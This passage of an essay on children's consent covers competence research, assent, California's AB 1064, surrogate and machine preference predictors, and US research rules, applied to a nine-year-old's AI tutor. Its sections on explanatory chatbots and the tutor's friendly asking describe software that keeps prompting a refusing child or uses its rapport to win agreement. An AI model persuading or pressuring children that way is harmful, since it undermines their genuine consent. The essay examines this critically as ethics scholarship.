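The Court of Appeal limited competent minors' power to refuse treatment in two cases of the early 1990s, *Re R* and *Re W*. It said that a doctor could treat a competent minor who refused if a parent or a court consented instead. Lord Donaldson reasoned that consent protects a doctor from being sued for touching a patient unlawfully, and that one valid consent is enough, whether it comes from the minor, a parent or a court. A minor's refusal therefore does not prevent a parent or a court from giving the consent the doctor needs.

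In other cases the judges found the minor incompetent by a standard so high that Cave doubts anyone of that age could have met it. Even Lord Balcombe, who sat in *Re W*, accepted that the ability to consent and the ability to refuse are logically the same.

The difference makes more sense as a rule about danger. These minors were refusing treatment that might save their lives, and agreeing to what a doctor recommends is seldom as risky. Martins, Eler and colleagues (2025), in *Is the capacity to consent different from the capacity to refuse treatments*, accept that a more harmful refusal requires a better understanding of the consequences. But they hold that doctors should generally respect an adolescent's refusal when the adolescent has that understanding.

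With training, by contrast, any risk comes from agreeing, and Ana loses nothing by refusing request (b). If the riskier answer requires more capacity, then a child needs less capacity to refuse training than to agree to it. Some research ethicists already treat data this way. *Sharing and Safeguarding Pediatric Data* (Patrinos, Knoppers and colleagues, 2022) recommends that researchers who share children's genetic and health data give each child an explanation suited to her age and, with few exceptions, exclude her from the study if she dissents.

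### What assent is for

Bioethicists who agree that a researcher should ask a nine-year-old still disagree about what her answer does.

Some people see asking for a child's agreement as a form of respect. The child has her own view of what happens to her, and going ahead without a word treats her like an object. So a doctor should talk to a child even when the operation will take place regardless. But a child who is asked and then finds that her answer made no difference may feel worse treated than one nobody asked. The American Academy of Pediatrics advised in 1995 that doctors should not ask for a patient's views without intending to weigh them seriously.

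Others value assent as practice in making decisions. *Adolescent Assent and Reconsent for Biobanking*, an article about stores of tissue and genetic data, describes how opportunities to decide may help young people learn to do it. It also warns that giving a child a hard choice too early can lead to a poor decision that narrows her later options. By this standard, agreeing to help train a general speech model would be poor practice for Ana, because she would never see any result and could not undo it. Choosing whether the tutor keeps today's recording would be much better, since she could choose differently tomorrow.

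A third group sees the child's refusal as a veto. In *Should Children Decide Whether They Are Enrolled in Nonbeneficial Research?* (2003), David Wendler and Seema Shah proposed that researchers should need a child's assent only from the age of 14, when they thought children had enough autonomy to make it necessary. But they would let a child of any age refuse research that offers her no benefit. A six-year-old who cries and pulls her arm away suffers if the nurse continues, whether or not she understands the study.

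This pair of rules works well for needles but badly for data. Ana feels nothing when an engineer adds her recordings to a training set, so a veto based on distress would never apply. The argument from respect works better here because it gives the company a reason to tell her about it.

The lower proposed age, seven, came from the US commission that also wrote the Belmont Report. The commission concluded in 1977 that children of seven can generally understand what researchers will do to them and say whether they want it. The federal regulations that followed set no age. *Ethical frameworks of informed consent in the age of pediatric precision medicine* (Chen, 2024) reports that studies have sought assent from six, from twelve, or up to the age of majority. The proposals of seven and fourteen conflict less than they seem to, because a child can understand what will happen to her years before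 she has settled values by which to judge it.

### The evidence on when children can decide

Hein, Troost and colleagues tested children's competence directly in *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research* (2014). They recruited 161 Dutch hospital patients aged 6 to 18 who were eligible for a real study. An interview of 15 to 20 minutes measured whether each child understood the study, could see what it meant for them, could reason about it and could express a choice. The researchers checked the results against experts' judgments.

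Children younger than 9.6 years were unlikely to be competent, and those older than 11.2 probably were. The best single cutoff was 10.4 years, with a sensitivity of 81 per cent and a specificity of 84 per cent, so a rule based on age alone would misclassify between one in six and one in five children.

Hein, Troost and colleagues (2015) analysed the same children a second time in *Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research* and found that age accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in competence, and intelligence for another 13 per cent. Neither experience of illness nor the risk of the study made a significant difference, though the finding on risk is weak because only 16 of the children were considering a high-risk study. Of the 60 children whom the experts found incompetent and whose parents gave an opinion, 33 had parents who thought them competent.

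On this basis, Hein, De Vries and colleagues (2015), in *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children*, recommend that from the age of 12 the child and a parent should both consent to research, as Dutch law already requires. For children between 10 and 12, they suggest assessing competence individually where it matters. They would still require a parent's consent because a child may reason well in a calm interview from values she will drop in two years, and because adolescents make worse decisions when they are upset or under pressure.

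Other results mostly point to the same ages. *Consent to research participation* reports that most of a group of German pupils aged 10 to 16 could correctly answer questions about a consent form. *Medical staff's sense of awareness of informed consent for adolescent cancer patients* describes the exception, a small study by Koelch and colleagues in which clinicians considered all 12 participants competent but a structured interview found that none were. The participants were aged 7 to 12 and had attention or behaviour disorders, so the study is weak evidence about children in general, but it does show how far a doctor's impression can differ from a test result.

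A consent screen is a worse setting than a hospital for seeking a child's agreement. In *Consenting for themselves*, Loades, Willis and colleagues (2025) gave 15 British teenagers aged 13 to 15 an information sheet about an online self-help study, then four multiple-choice questions. Seven answered every question correctly, but only three of those seven showed full understanding when asked to explain the study in their own words. Some participants had confused the study with the interview itself, which accounts for part of the gap. Still, a company that relied on a short quiz would have passed four teenagers who could not fully explain what they were agreeing to.

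Children's grasp of data looks weaker still. In focus groups for *I Make Up a Silly Name* (2019), Jun Zhao, Ge Wang, Carys Dally and colleagues found that 29 British children aged 6 to 10 spoke sensibly about not giving out their real names but were much less aware of online tracking. For *Toys That Listen* (2017), Emily McReynolds, Sarah Hubbard, Timothy Lau and colleagues watched children play with internet-connected talking toys and found that the children often did not realise that other people might hear what they told the toy. Neither study covered model training, which is harder to understand than online tracking or being overheard through a toy. A patient in a drug trial can picture the tablets and the extra blood tests, but a child who gives her voice to a training set has almost nothing to picture. The age of 11 or 12 is therefore probably too optimistic for training, unless somebody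 finds a much better way to explain it.

### California's attempt

Assembly Bill 1064, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in California in 2025, would have let children aged 13 to 15 decide for themselves whether to consent to AI training on their personal information. The bill would have prohibited developers from knowingly or recklessly training certain AI systems on a child's personal information without consent for that specific purpose. A parent would have given consent for a younger child. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood that May, gives the penalty as $25,000 for each violation.

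COPPA covers only children under 13, so the bill would have required consent from most of these teenagers where none is required now, without taking any power from their parents. California's general privacy law already draws a line at 13 for the sale of children's data.

However, the rule applied only to "covered products", meaning companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm a child, for instance by creating a damaging emotional attachment, and systems that did things like score children's social behaviour or read their emotions. The bill also banned developers from making such products for children. A 14-year-old could therefore have let a company train a companion chatbot on her messages even though the company had to keep her from using it. Companies could also have trained an ordinary chatbot or image generator on her data without asking. A general speech model like the one in request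 (b) would have fallen under the rule only if Ana's recordings counted as biometric information.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He supported its aim and wanted adolescents to learn to use AI safely, but objected that its broad restrictions on conversational AI might in effect ban minors from using it. His reasons concerned access to chatbots and did not address who should consent to training.

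### A machine that explains

Better explanations might help children who understand too little to decide, and Allen and colleagues hope language models can provide them in hospitals. Their proposal for Emily, the 11-year-old awaiting spinal surgery, is part of a three-stage pathway.

Parents decide for a young child. The system explains the procedure to her, records her views, and passes any disagreement to the staff without trying to resolve it. Once a clinician judges a child under 16 to be Gillick competent, the system should keep what she tells it confidential and avoid favouring her parents' view. At 16 or 17, it should treat her as capable from the start, and her parents may use it only if she agrees. But a parent must first authorise the system for anyone under 16, so a competent 15-year-old who wanted to keep her questions private might have to start by asking a parent.

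The proposal includes invented cases but no trial. Some supporting evidence comes from older interactive tools, which improved parents' and children's understanding of clinical trials. Allen and colleagues also show how a model can adjust to age by printing ChatGPT's explanations of an endoscopy for an eight-year-old and for a twelve-year-old. In an endoscopy, a doctor passes a small camera into the body.

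The pair also shows a problem, because simplifying the explanation removed some of the reasons the younger child might have had for saying no. The older child learns that most people feel no pain, that it might feel a little weird, and that the doctor may take a sample. The younger child reads that she might get sleepy, so that it "doesn't hurt at all", but she reads nothing about a sample.

Allen and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which gives reasons, from coercion and manipulation, which controls information or exploits biases for the manipulator's own ends. A doctor may reason with a reluctant patient before the patient decides. Once a competent patient has refused, they argue, repeated prompting would probably be coercion, and software can keep prompting long after a doctor has had to move on to the next patient. Younger children are especially vulnerable because they tend to treat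 digital agents as people and have a limited ability to recognise when someone is trying to persuade them. The proposed safeguards include watching for distress, telling families at the outset that the paediatrician can read the conversations, and having a clinician review every conversation.

### When nobody asks, and when the asker is too good

Assent requires a moment when the child can refuse, and there is usually no such moment in training. Companies tend to train on data they gathered earlier for some other reason. By the time an engineer chooses Ana's recordings, she may have finished with the tutor and forgotten it. A company that scrapes pictures from the web has had no contact with the children in them.

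Defenders of assent can reply that a company in touch with the child could create a moment to ask for it. The tutoring company could ask Ana before her recordings leave its servers, then wait a month in case she changes her mind. Asking before release matters because, as Patrinos and colleagues point out, researchers cannot retrieve data that others have already used, and nobody can pick one child's records out of an anonymised set. The company can also ask again as she grows up, though a later refusal will have little effect on a model already trained on her recordings.

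If silence is not assent, anyone who holds that training requires a child's assent must conclude that companies may not train on scraped pictures or writing by identifiable children whom they cannot reach. That would exclude a lot of material. Anyone who thinks it excludes too much needs a source of authority for the training other than assent.

The second difficulty is that even if the company asks, Ana's yes may show only that she likes her tutor. It has been encouraging her for months, and if it asks in its friendly voice whether her recordings may be used to help other children learn to read, she will very likely say yes.

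An AI tutor isn't justified in persuading children to agree just because parents and teachers persuade them all the time, since parents and teachers seldom sell what they obtain. It would be better for someone with no stake in the result to ask the child once, in a short fixed wording, with no reward, and with refusing as easy as agreeing. Regulators could also measure the tutor's influence by having the tutor ask one group of children and a neutral adult ask another. If 95 per cent agree when the tutor asks and 60 per cent when the adult does, much of the agreement is due to the tutor.

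Asking for assent also takes children's time and attention. A girl who has to approve every use of her data will soon tap yes just to get back to her book, as adults do. Assent is worth seeking for the few uses that matter, and a company doesn't need to ask about data it never collects.

### Ana's three requests

For request (a), to adapt the tutor to her, Ana should know that it listens to her, keeps recordings and uses them to choose her texts. A nine-year-old can understand that. If she objects, the company should offer lessons without stored recordings if it can. Otherwise, her parents may still insist, as they may with homework, because she benefits.

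Request (b), to pass the recordings to the partner, needs agreement from both Ana and a parent. At nine, she is below the age at which Hein and colleagues found competence likely, so her agreement alone cannot authorise the transfer. If she refuses, the recordings should not be passed on, even if her parents are keen, because she gains nothing from the training. A shrug counts as a refusal here. From age 12, the partner would need her full consent as well as a parent's, and under California's age rule she would decide alone at 13.

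For request (c), the agent should not book the speech assessment until someone has talked to Ana about it. She may be embarrassed about the sounds, or afraid of missing football, and her answer should affect which clinic the family chooses and when she goes. She has no veto, because she may need the help and cannot yet judge how going without it would affect her. If she were 15 and understood what the assessment involved, an English clinic could accept her own consent, and the agent would then need her approval before it sent her records anywhere.

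## The case for what the child would want

Ana's parents can decide for her, and Ana can say what she thinks at nine, but neither gives the company Ana's own considered decision about the use of her voice. Some writers think her parents should try to work out that decision by asking what Ana would say if she understood the requests. This standard is called substituted judgment when it is applied to adults who have lost competence. Ana has never been competent, so anyone who applies it to her needs evidence other than choices she made while competent. Theologians in the 1970s tried to derive a child's choice from what the child ought to want. Philosophers have looked to the adult the child will become, and some bioethicists now ask whether software could predict the choice.

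### What a child ought to want

The dispute began with medical research that cannot benefit the child, such as taking blood from a healthy child for comparison with sick ones. In *The Patient as Person* (1970), the Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey argued that nobody may enter a child in such a study. He saw investigator and subject as partners in a common cause, which a person can join only by agreeing to it. He made an exception for emergencies, when a doctor may presume the consent of someone in extreme danger. He also allowed parents to permit an untested treatment for a gravely ill child when other remedies have failed, because it may help her. But they may not volunteer her for the good of others. Ramsey thought this would wrong her even if it did her no harm, just as touching an adult without consent wrongs him even if it leaves no mark.

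Richard McCormick, a Jesuit theologian, answered in 1974. Byrne (1979), in *Non-Therapeutic Experimentation on Children*, a priest's short account of the quarrel, sets out McCormick's reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Parents may consent to treatment for a sick child.
2. Their consent is legitimate because the child would agree if she could.
3. She would agree because she ought to, since life and health are goods that every human being ought to pursue.
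4. Human beings are social, so part of each person's good lies in the good of others, and everyone ought to support it when doing so costs almost nothing.
5. Some research involves no discernible risk and no notable pain or inconvenience, and promises considerable benefit to others. A child ought to take part in it, so she would agree, and her parents may consent for her.

McCormick held that parents could not presume the child's agreement if a study carried a real risk, however much other people stood to gain.

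The third step is the weakest, because people often refuse to do what they ought to do. Most healthy adults probably ought to give blood, and many never will, but no hospital may take it from them by arguing that they would agree if they were better people. Requiring consent protects a person's freedom to refuse, even when refusing is selfish. Ramsey made this point in replies from 1976 and 1977, according to *The Ramsey-McCormick Debate*, a guide to the literature from the German ethics centre DRZE. He argued that if researchers may treat a child as an adult who wills what he should, they may treat any unwilling adult the same way.

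McCormick's argument also gives parents little role. If Ana's duty to help others justifies using her recordings, her mother's permission adds no justification, and her mother's refusal only keeps Ana from fulfilling that duty. McCormick's later writing can be read as relying on the duty itself, with parental consent as a safeguard. This position is coherent, but it no longer depends on what the child would want.

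The second step is also doubtful. William May, another theologian, held that parents may have a sick child treated because they are obliged to care for her, and that her imagined consent plays no part. Byrne agreed, adding that a child "has no history as a moral agent" from which to presume a choice.

Ramsey's argument is weakest where it moves from using a child without her consent to using her as a mere means. He drew on Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means to someone else's end. The word "merely" matters. An army uses a conscript for its own purposes, but his officers may not do whatever they like with him. Researchers who keep the risk negligible, ask the parents and stop when the child objects also respect her as more than an instrument. Taken literally, Ramsey's rule would prohibit a psychologist from watching children play or asking them harmless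 questions. He accepted this, and where important research conflicted with the rule, he thought it better to "sin bravely" by forgoing the research than by using the child.

Byrne took a position between theirs. He rejected presumed consent altogether but let parents permit simple procedures with no discernible risk, provided they took account of how the child reacted. A young child usually makes it clear whether she minds being touched. Her reaction can guide parents when a doctor uses a stethoscope but not when they decide about Ana's recordings, for the same reason that a veto based on distress doesn't work for them.

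### Reasons that any child would have

Later writers tried to keep the idea of hypothetical agreement without McCormick's claims about duty. Stephen Toulmin proposed asking whether a child could reasonably object if she understood what was at stake. This avoids giving infants obligations, but adults must still decide which objections are reasonable. Also, when the person affected is an adult, many things that nobody could reasonably object to still require consent.

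Dan Brock, who gave the best-known account of the usual order of standards for adults, imagined children choosing a policy on research without knowing which generation they belonged to. A child who might live before or after a medical discovery would accept some risk in return for the benefits of other children's participation. Litton (2008), in *Non-Beneficial Pediatric Research and the Best Interests Standard*, objects that these children would simply add up the benefits and burdens. Unless Brock adds something to his account, they might agree to expose a few children in state care to serious danger because the total gain would be large. Litton also doubts that fairness between generations can work like fairness among people who trade benefits, since today's subjects can do nothing for yesterday's.

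Litton compares three policies from the standpoint of each child: a ban on research that does not benefit its subjects, permission with a very low limit on risk, and permission with a higher limit. Each child has reason to prefer the very low limit to a ban, because without such research doctors either withhold useful medicines from children or prescribe them based on evidence from adults. Each child has good reason to reject the higher limit, because a few arbitrarily chosen children would suffer serious harm for the benefit of the rest.

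Litton's argument is the most defensible version of the argument from hypothetical agreement, but it concerns what any child has reason to accept, so Ana's parents cannot conclude from it that she herself would say yes. It also depends on children benefiting. If the partner company uses the recordings to build a model that understands children with reading difficulties, Ana belongs to the group that stands to gain, but the argument gives her no reason to agree if the company builds call-centre software.

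### The adult she will become

Victor Worsfold, writing in the same years as Ramsey and McCormick, proposed that adults deciding for a child should be able to argue that she will accept their decision once her ability to reason has developed. His test relies on a judgment she may actually make one day instead of a choice she never made.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg's *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) is the best-known argument for protecting the future adult. It argues that children hold in trust certain rights that only adults can exercise, such as choosing a religion or a spouse, and that other people can violate these rights before the child is able to use them. For example, cutting off a baby's legs would violate her right to walk down the street when she is older, even though she cannot walk yet.

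Feinberg's right to an open future is easier to apply than substituted judgment, because Ana's parents do not have to guess what she will choose at 25, as long as they avoid making decisions now that she could make for herself then. Doctors already apply the idea to genetic tests. When a disease begins in adulthood and knowing about it early would not help to prevent or treat it, professional guidance generally advises waiting until the child can decide whether she wants to know, because no one can unlearn the result.

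But parents cannot keep every future open. A family that spends its Saturdays on the violin closes off a career in football, and raising a child in one language makes others harder. The philosopher Claudia Mills made this objection to Feinberg in her 2003 article "The Child's Right to an Open Future?" His defenders can answer that the right protects the most important choices, those that shape a whole life. On that reading, the right is a weak objection to request (b), because adding one nine-year-old's voice to a large training set closes off no career or belief. Ana would lose only the decision about whether to contribute it. The right matters much more if the recordings remain identifiable and circulate, since a record of a child's reading difficulties might one day reach an employer or insurer who knows her name.

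Researchers who store children's tissue and data have a procedure, usually called reconsent, for letting participants decide for themselves once they are old enough. The US office that oversees research on human subjects advises that a parent's permission and a child's assent are not equivalent to an adult's consent. Researchers who still use identifiable samples or data when a participant reaches the age of consent should therefore ask for her consent, unless an ethics board waives the requirement. If the samples can no longer be linked to her, the duty usually no longer applies, and researchers have no practical way to ask.

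The Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children, a large British study that has followed families around Bristol since the early 1990s, shows one way to ask children for their own decision once they are adults. When the children turned 18, researchers posted them an explanation of how the study planned to use their health and administrative records, with a form for agreeing or objecting. The researchers did not extract the records of anyone who objected or had not been sent the material. People who received the letter and never replied stayed in, so the procedure gave participants a chance to refuse but did not establish that they had all agreed.

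The main practical difficulty is reaching people again, even for researchers whom families know well. A little over 5,000 of the study's roughly 14,000 children attended its clinic at about 17. Some who stayed away may still have been reachable, but a company that last heard from Ana when she was nine would have much more trouble finding her. Some ethicists also doubt that fresh consent is always worth seeking. In *Reconsidering the Need for Reconsent at 18* (2018), Benjamin Berkman, Dana Howard and David Wendler questioned whether researchers should have to seek it in every study, since many young adults will not answer and science then loses their data even though they never objected.

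Their point is stronger for a university study of asthma than for a commercial speech model. Researchers running a public study with ethical review can argue that silence probably does not mean objection. A company that profits from the recordings has less claim to that assumption, and it would be fairer to let permission lapse when Ana does not reply. Asking her at 18 also conflicts with privacy, because the company must keep her name, her contact details and a link to her recordings for nine years, although American rules on children's data now forbid companies to keep such information indefinitely. A parent or an independent trustee could hold the link instead.

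Reconsent can also do little about a model the partner has already trained. Asking Ana at 18 could let her decide how the recordings are used from then on, but the first use would still have been someone else's decision.

### How software predicts a patient's choice

Interest in predicting patients' preferences began with evidence that surrogates, the people who now make the guesses, are often wrong. Researchers give a competent patient and the patient's surrogate the same imaginary medical situation separately, then compare the patient's choice with the surrogate's prediction. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs and more than 19,000 answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time on a simple choice between accepting and refusing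 treatment. Surrogates did no better when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

Relatives may predict a patient's wishes less accurately when the question is about taking part in research. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) cites a study in which surrogates identified those wishes correctly in only a little over half of cases. A question about research is closer to request (b) than a question about resuscitation is.

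Annette Rid and Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor (P3). Researchers would ask a large sample of people what treatment they would choose for imagined illnesses and record each person's age, sex and other characteristics. A program would find which characteristics go with which choices. If a 65-year-old woman with advanced cancer could no longer speak for herself, the program would estimate her preference from the answers of thousands of people like her.

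A Swiss team built the first working example with machine learning. According to *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), a summary of the study from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine in Munich, the team used data from 1,811 participants in a long-running European survey of people aged 50 and over. It trained three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One used demographic data, another used information likely to be in a medical record, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. Accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, and all three did better than the participants' own partners.

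The margin over Shalowitz's 68 per cent is small, and the two figures come from different questions, so the comparison with partners in the same sample is better evidence. That comparison shows that a model can predict a person's answer better than their husband or wife can, but it covers only one question, which many older people have thought about. This leaves open how well the model would predict answers to questions its subjects have never considered.

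Critics of the P3 object that it would treat a patient according to what people like her want, even if she had her own reasons for wanting something else. In reply, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed the P4, a predictor based on personal data, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Engineers would start with a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. They would then fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on text by or about the patient, which might include emails, blog posts, medical records, questionnaire answers and even shopping history. They could give the medical records more weight by training the model on them more often.

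The proposal begins with S, a 26-year-old married woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and her parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding. A P3 might predict that most young women of her background would refuse it, while a P4 trained on what she wrote might predict that she would very probably accept it.

### The 2026 criticisms

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the P4 isn't useful. If S once wrote to a friend that she would hate to live on a feeding tube, her family should read the message, with its date and context, instead of a model's paraphrase. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will still give an answer that sounds like her, but it will rely on patterns in other people's text and so work like a P3.

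Marchegiani's example of Alice shows how this could go wrong even when the evidence exists. Alice spent most of her life in a church that regards withdrawing life support as a sin, and her messages are full of its teaching. Recently she told a close friend that she was having doubts, but she kept repeating the church's view to her family for fear of their judgment. Fine-tuning tends to favour what a person said most often, so the model would probably predict her choice from the belief she was starting to doubt. Marchegiani would rather have software search a patient's messages and return the relevant ones word for word, for and against, so that the family can weigh them. This would intrude on the patient's privacy, because relatives would read messages the patient never meant them to see.

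Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that the objections call for better design and proper tests. They concede that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of the P4. They point to the Swiss results, which they note came from a team that included two of their critics, and to an experiment in which a model with access to interviews predicted people's attitudes with about 85 per cent accuracy. Marchegiani answers that this experiment is poor evidence for the P4 because it gave the model the interview transcripts directly and involved no fine-tuning.

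Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From Inferring Preferences to Enabling Choice*, object on more basic grounds that a person's deliberate statement of what she wants respects her autonomy more robustly than even a highly accurate prediction. They would therefore put the effort into helping people write advance directives. Earp and colleagues can fairly reply that most patients never write one, and that their families still need something to guide them. But both sides are arguing about people who could once have written a directive.

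### Why the method needs a past that Ana lacks

The method depends at each stage on the person having once been competent, beginning with the data. The Swiss models learned from adults who could answer for themselves. If researchers surveyed nine-year-olds about AI training, they would learn what nine-year-olds say, which is the same kind of evidence as asking Ana but less specific to her. If they surveyed adults from similar families, they would learn about people who grew up before children talked to software every day. A P4 has the same difficulty. Fine-tuned on Ana's school stories and chats with the tutor, it might become very good at imitating a nine-year-old, but her parents can already ask Ana herself. To predict what a mature Ana would think, the model would have to predict how she will change, and it could learn how people change only from other people, which would make it a group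 predictor again.

Predictions about children also take much longer to test. Researchers can check a predictor of adults' preferences by asking competent patients what they want and comparing the answers with its output the same week. To check a prediction about what Ana will think as an adult, they would have to wait at least nine years, and by then everything else in her life would also have shaped her views.

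A deeper problem is whether a prediction of what a child would want has any authority, because substituted judgment gets its authority from values that someone held while competent. *Clarifying substituted judgement* (Phillips and Wendler, 2014) tries to improve the standard by having surrogates promote the kind of life the patient valued instead of guessing what the patient would choose. A man who disliked needles but wanted above all to live might then receive an injection he would have refused. Even this looser standard requires that the patient valued some kind of life while competent, and the paper leaves children as a separate question.

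### What a prediction for a child would predict

Wilkinson and colleagues take up that question and imagine a version of the P4 for children. Their example follows a real British case. Hannah had leukaemia at four, and chemotherapy damaged her heart. At 12 she refused a transplant, although doctors thought she would probably die within months without one. She said she would not change her mind, but she did, and had the operation. At 18 she said she was glad.

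A predictor could estimate what Hannah's adult self would decide if she could come back and choose for the 12-year-old, or whether her adult self will be glad of the decision that others made. These are different questions, and evidence collected later usually bears on the second. Someone may be glad of an operation she would never have chosen, partly because having it changed her.

Decisions can also create the preferences that seem to justify them. Suppose Ana's parents let the partner train on her voice, and she grows up in a household where this is normal. At 18 she may approve without much thought. Had they refused and explained why, she might have become an adult who guards her data and is grateful for the refusal. A predictor could then correctly forecast approval of either choice, which would not help her parents decide. People can also regret a hard choice whichever way they made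 it. And if Hannah had died at 13, nobody could have asked her as an adult, so the evidence about how people later judge such refusals comes only from those who survived.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a future self has no authority to decide for a present child, partly because the decision may affect which adult comes to exist. It is also unclear which adult should count, since Ana may think one thing at 18 and another at 40. But a prediction that she will regret a decision can still be evidence about what would be good for her. Wilkinson and colleagues would therefore use a predictor of her later views, if one could be built, within the best interests standard. They think it has the most promise for adolescents who can partly decide for themselves, and very little for young children, whose adult values are too uncertain.

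That conclusion gives up most of what made substituted judgment attractive, because a predicted preference cannot take priority over other people's ideas of a child's welfare if it counts only as evidence about that welfare. For adults, a model with 80 per cent accuracy could be worth using because it would predict their wishes better than their relatives can. But Wilkinson and colleagues point out that it is hard to say whether an 80 per cent accurate forecast of a child's future wishes would be better than her parents' judgment of her interests, because the two answer different questions.

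A predictor of this kind would also need a lot of data about the child. To predict whether Ana would mind a company using recordings of her reading practice, someone would have to collect her messages, searches and answers to questionnaires about her values. If the company that wanted the recordings also ran the predictor, it would benefit from forecasts of approval, and any bias would affect every family it served.

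### What Ana would want

Request (a), to adapt the tutor to Ana, raises little difficulty. She wants to read and dislikes reading in front of strangers, so a tutor that listens privately suits her. Her parents can act on these preferences without predicting what she will want as an adult. The company should let her delete the recordings when she is older, or sooner if she asks.

Request (b), to pass the recordings to the partner, should wait. Nobody knows what Ana would want, and no software can yet predict it. McCormick's argument would apply to the request only if the risk were indiscernible and the model were expected to benefit others considerably, and even then it would show that Ana ought to agree, not that she would. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that when a decision about a child can be put off until she is competent, there is often strong reason to put it off. This decision can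 be put off because Ana loses nothing by the delay. When she is 18, the partner could ask her permission to use the recordings made when she was nine. Developers would then get children's speech from adults who had agreed to its use, but they would wait years for it, and someone would have to store the recordings safely in the meantime.

Request (c), to let an agent book a speech assessment, cannot wait in the same way, because waiting nine years would itself be a decision to leave Ana without help. As an adult, she would very probably be glad that her parents had the sounds checked, and they may treat that as a reason to go ahead. The agent can help by finding what she has actually said, for instance that she is afraid of missing football on Thursdays, and showing it to her parents before they choose a clinic and time. It should not answer the intake form's questions in her voice or report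 a predicted preference as if she had expressed it.

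## The case for limits that no consent can lift

Parents cannot send a nine-year-old to work in a factory, even if she wants to go. Some people think the law should treat certain uses of AI the same way, so that no one's agreement could permit them. Legislators or regulators would decide what companies may do to children, and companies would ask families only about things within those limits. By contrast, asking Ana's parents, asking Ana and working out what she would want all assume that the right person's agreement could permit any of the company's requests.

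The US Supreme Court accepted a limit of this kind in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944). Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness, took her nine-year-old niece Betty onto the street one evening to offer religious magazines to passers-by. Prince was Betty's guardian, and Betty wanted to go. But Massachusetts did not let girls under 18 sell things in the street, and the justices upheld Prince's conviction. Parents may be free to "become martyrs themselves", they wrote, but not to make martyrs of their children. Betty probably came to no harm that evening, so the case also shows that such rules sometimes stop a family from doing something harmless that matters to them.

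### The ceiling in research

The most developed example is subpart D, the American rules for research with children, which HHS issued in 1983. Before a study begins, an ethics committee called an institutional review board must decide which of four categories the study falls into.

| Type of study | What the study must satisfy | Parental permission |
|---|---|---|
| No more than minimal risk | No further test of risk or benefit | One parent can be enough |
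| More than minimal risk, but may benefit the child directly | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good for the child as the alternatives | One parent can be enough |
| A minor increase over minimal risk, with no direct benefit | The experience resembles what the child's situation already involves, and the study is likely to yield vital knowledge about her disorder or condition | Both parents, with some exceptions |
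| Any other study | It addresses a serious problem affecting children, and the health secretary approves it after consulting experts and the public | Both parents, with some exceptions |

The exceptions cover a parent who is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, and families where only one parent has legal responsibility. In every category, the board must also check that the researchers will seek assent from children capable of giving it. Assent is not necessary if the study offers an important health benefit that the child cannot get elsewhere.

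Suppose researchers want an extra sample of spinal fluid from children with leukaemia. A review board might approve the study as a minor increase over minimal risk, because these children already have needles put into their spines during treatment. The board could not approve the same procedure on that basis for a healthy brother, even if he volunteered and his parents consented, because he has no condition to study and nothing in his life resembles the procedure. Only the health secretary could make an exception, and his parents would still have to agree.

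Agreement therefore comes second in these rules, but a parent's refusal can still stop a safe study. The board can waive parental permission where requiring it would not protect the child, as in some research on abuse or neglect, but only if it substitutes another safeguard. When a ward of the state takes part in a study in either of the last two categories, she must also have an advocate with no ties to the researchers or to the organisation looking after her.

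The rules apply to research that HHS conducts or funds. HHS's guide to them, *Children*, adds that parallel rules cover products regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. A company that trains a speech model with its own money normally doesn't need a board's review. If a board did review request (b), it would find no direct benefit to Ana, and it would be hard to argue that a general speech model produces vital knowledge about her reading difficulty. The board could approve the request only as minimal risk, and whether training is that safe is a technical question.

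### Where a parent's discretion ends

Research rules cover studies that doctors propose. In ordinary medical care, the harder question is when a court may overrule parents. Bioethicists disagree about whether the court should consider what harms the child or what is best for her.

In defending the harm threshold, Diekema treats raising children as a basic liberty. He draws on John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and he measures harm to a child by her basic needs. The state may step in if a parent's choice puts those needs at serious risk, intervention would work, and nothing milder would. Diekema accepts that "harm" is vague. His main objection to the best interests standard is that it gives the wrong reason for intervening, because parents make less than ideal choices every day and nobody thinks the state should correct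 them.

Archard and colleagues reply that Mill's principle protects a person's freedom over their own life, and a child's life is not her parents' own. Mill complained that people treated a man's children as if they were literally part of him. Archard and colleagues also question whether parents know best. A mother knows what her son likes and fears better than any doctor does, but she can't tell from this which drug will work, and her love for him can make it harder for her to judge.

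Supporters of the threshold note that English law already requires one to be met before a court can take a child into care. Archard and colleagues answer that parents can lose their child through a care order, while a dispute over treatment concerns one decision by parents who brought the child to hospital. They still want judges to take parents' views into account, since going against a family can hurt the child too.

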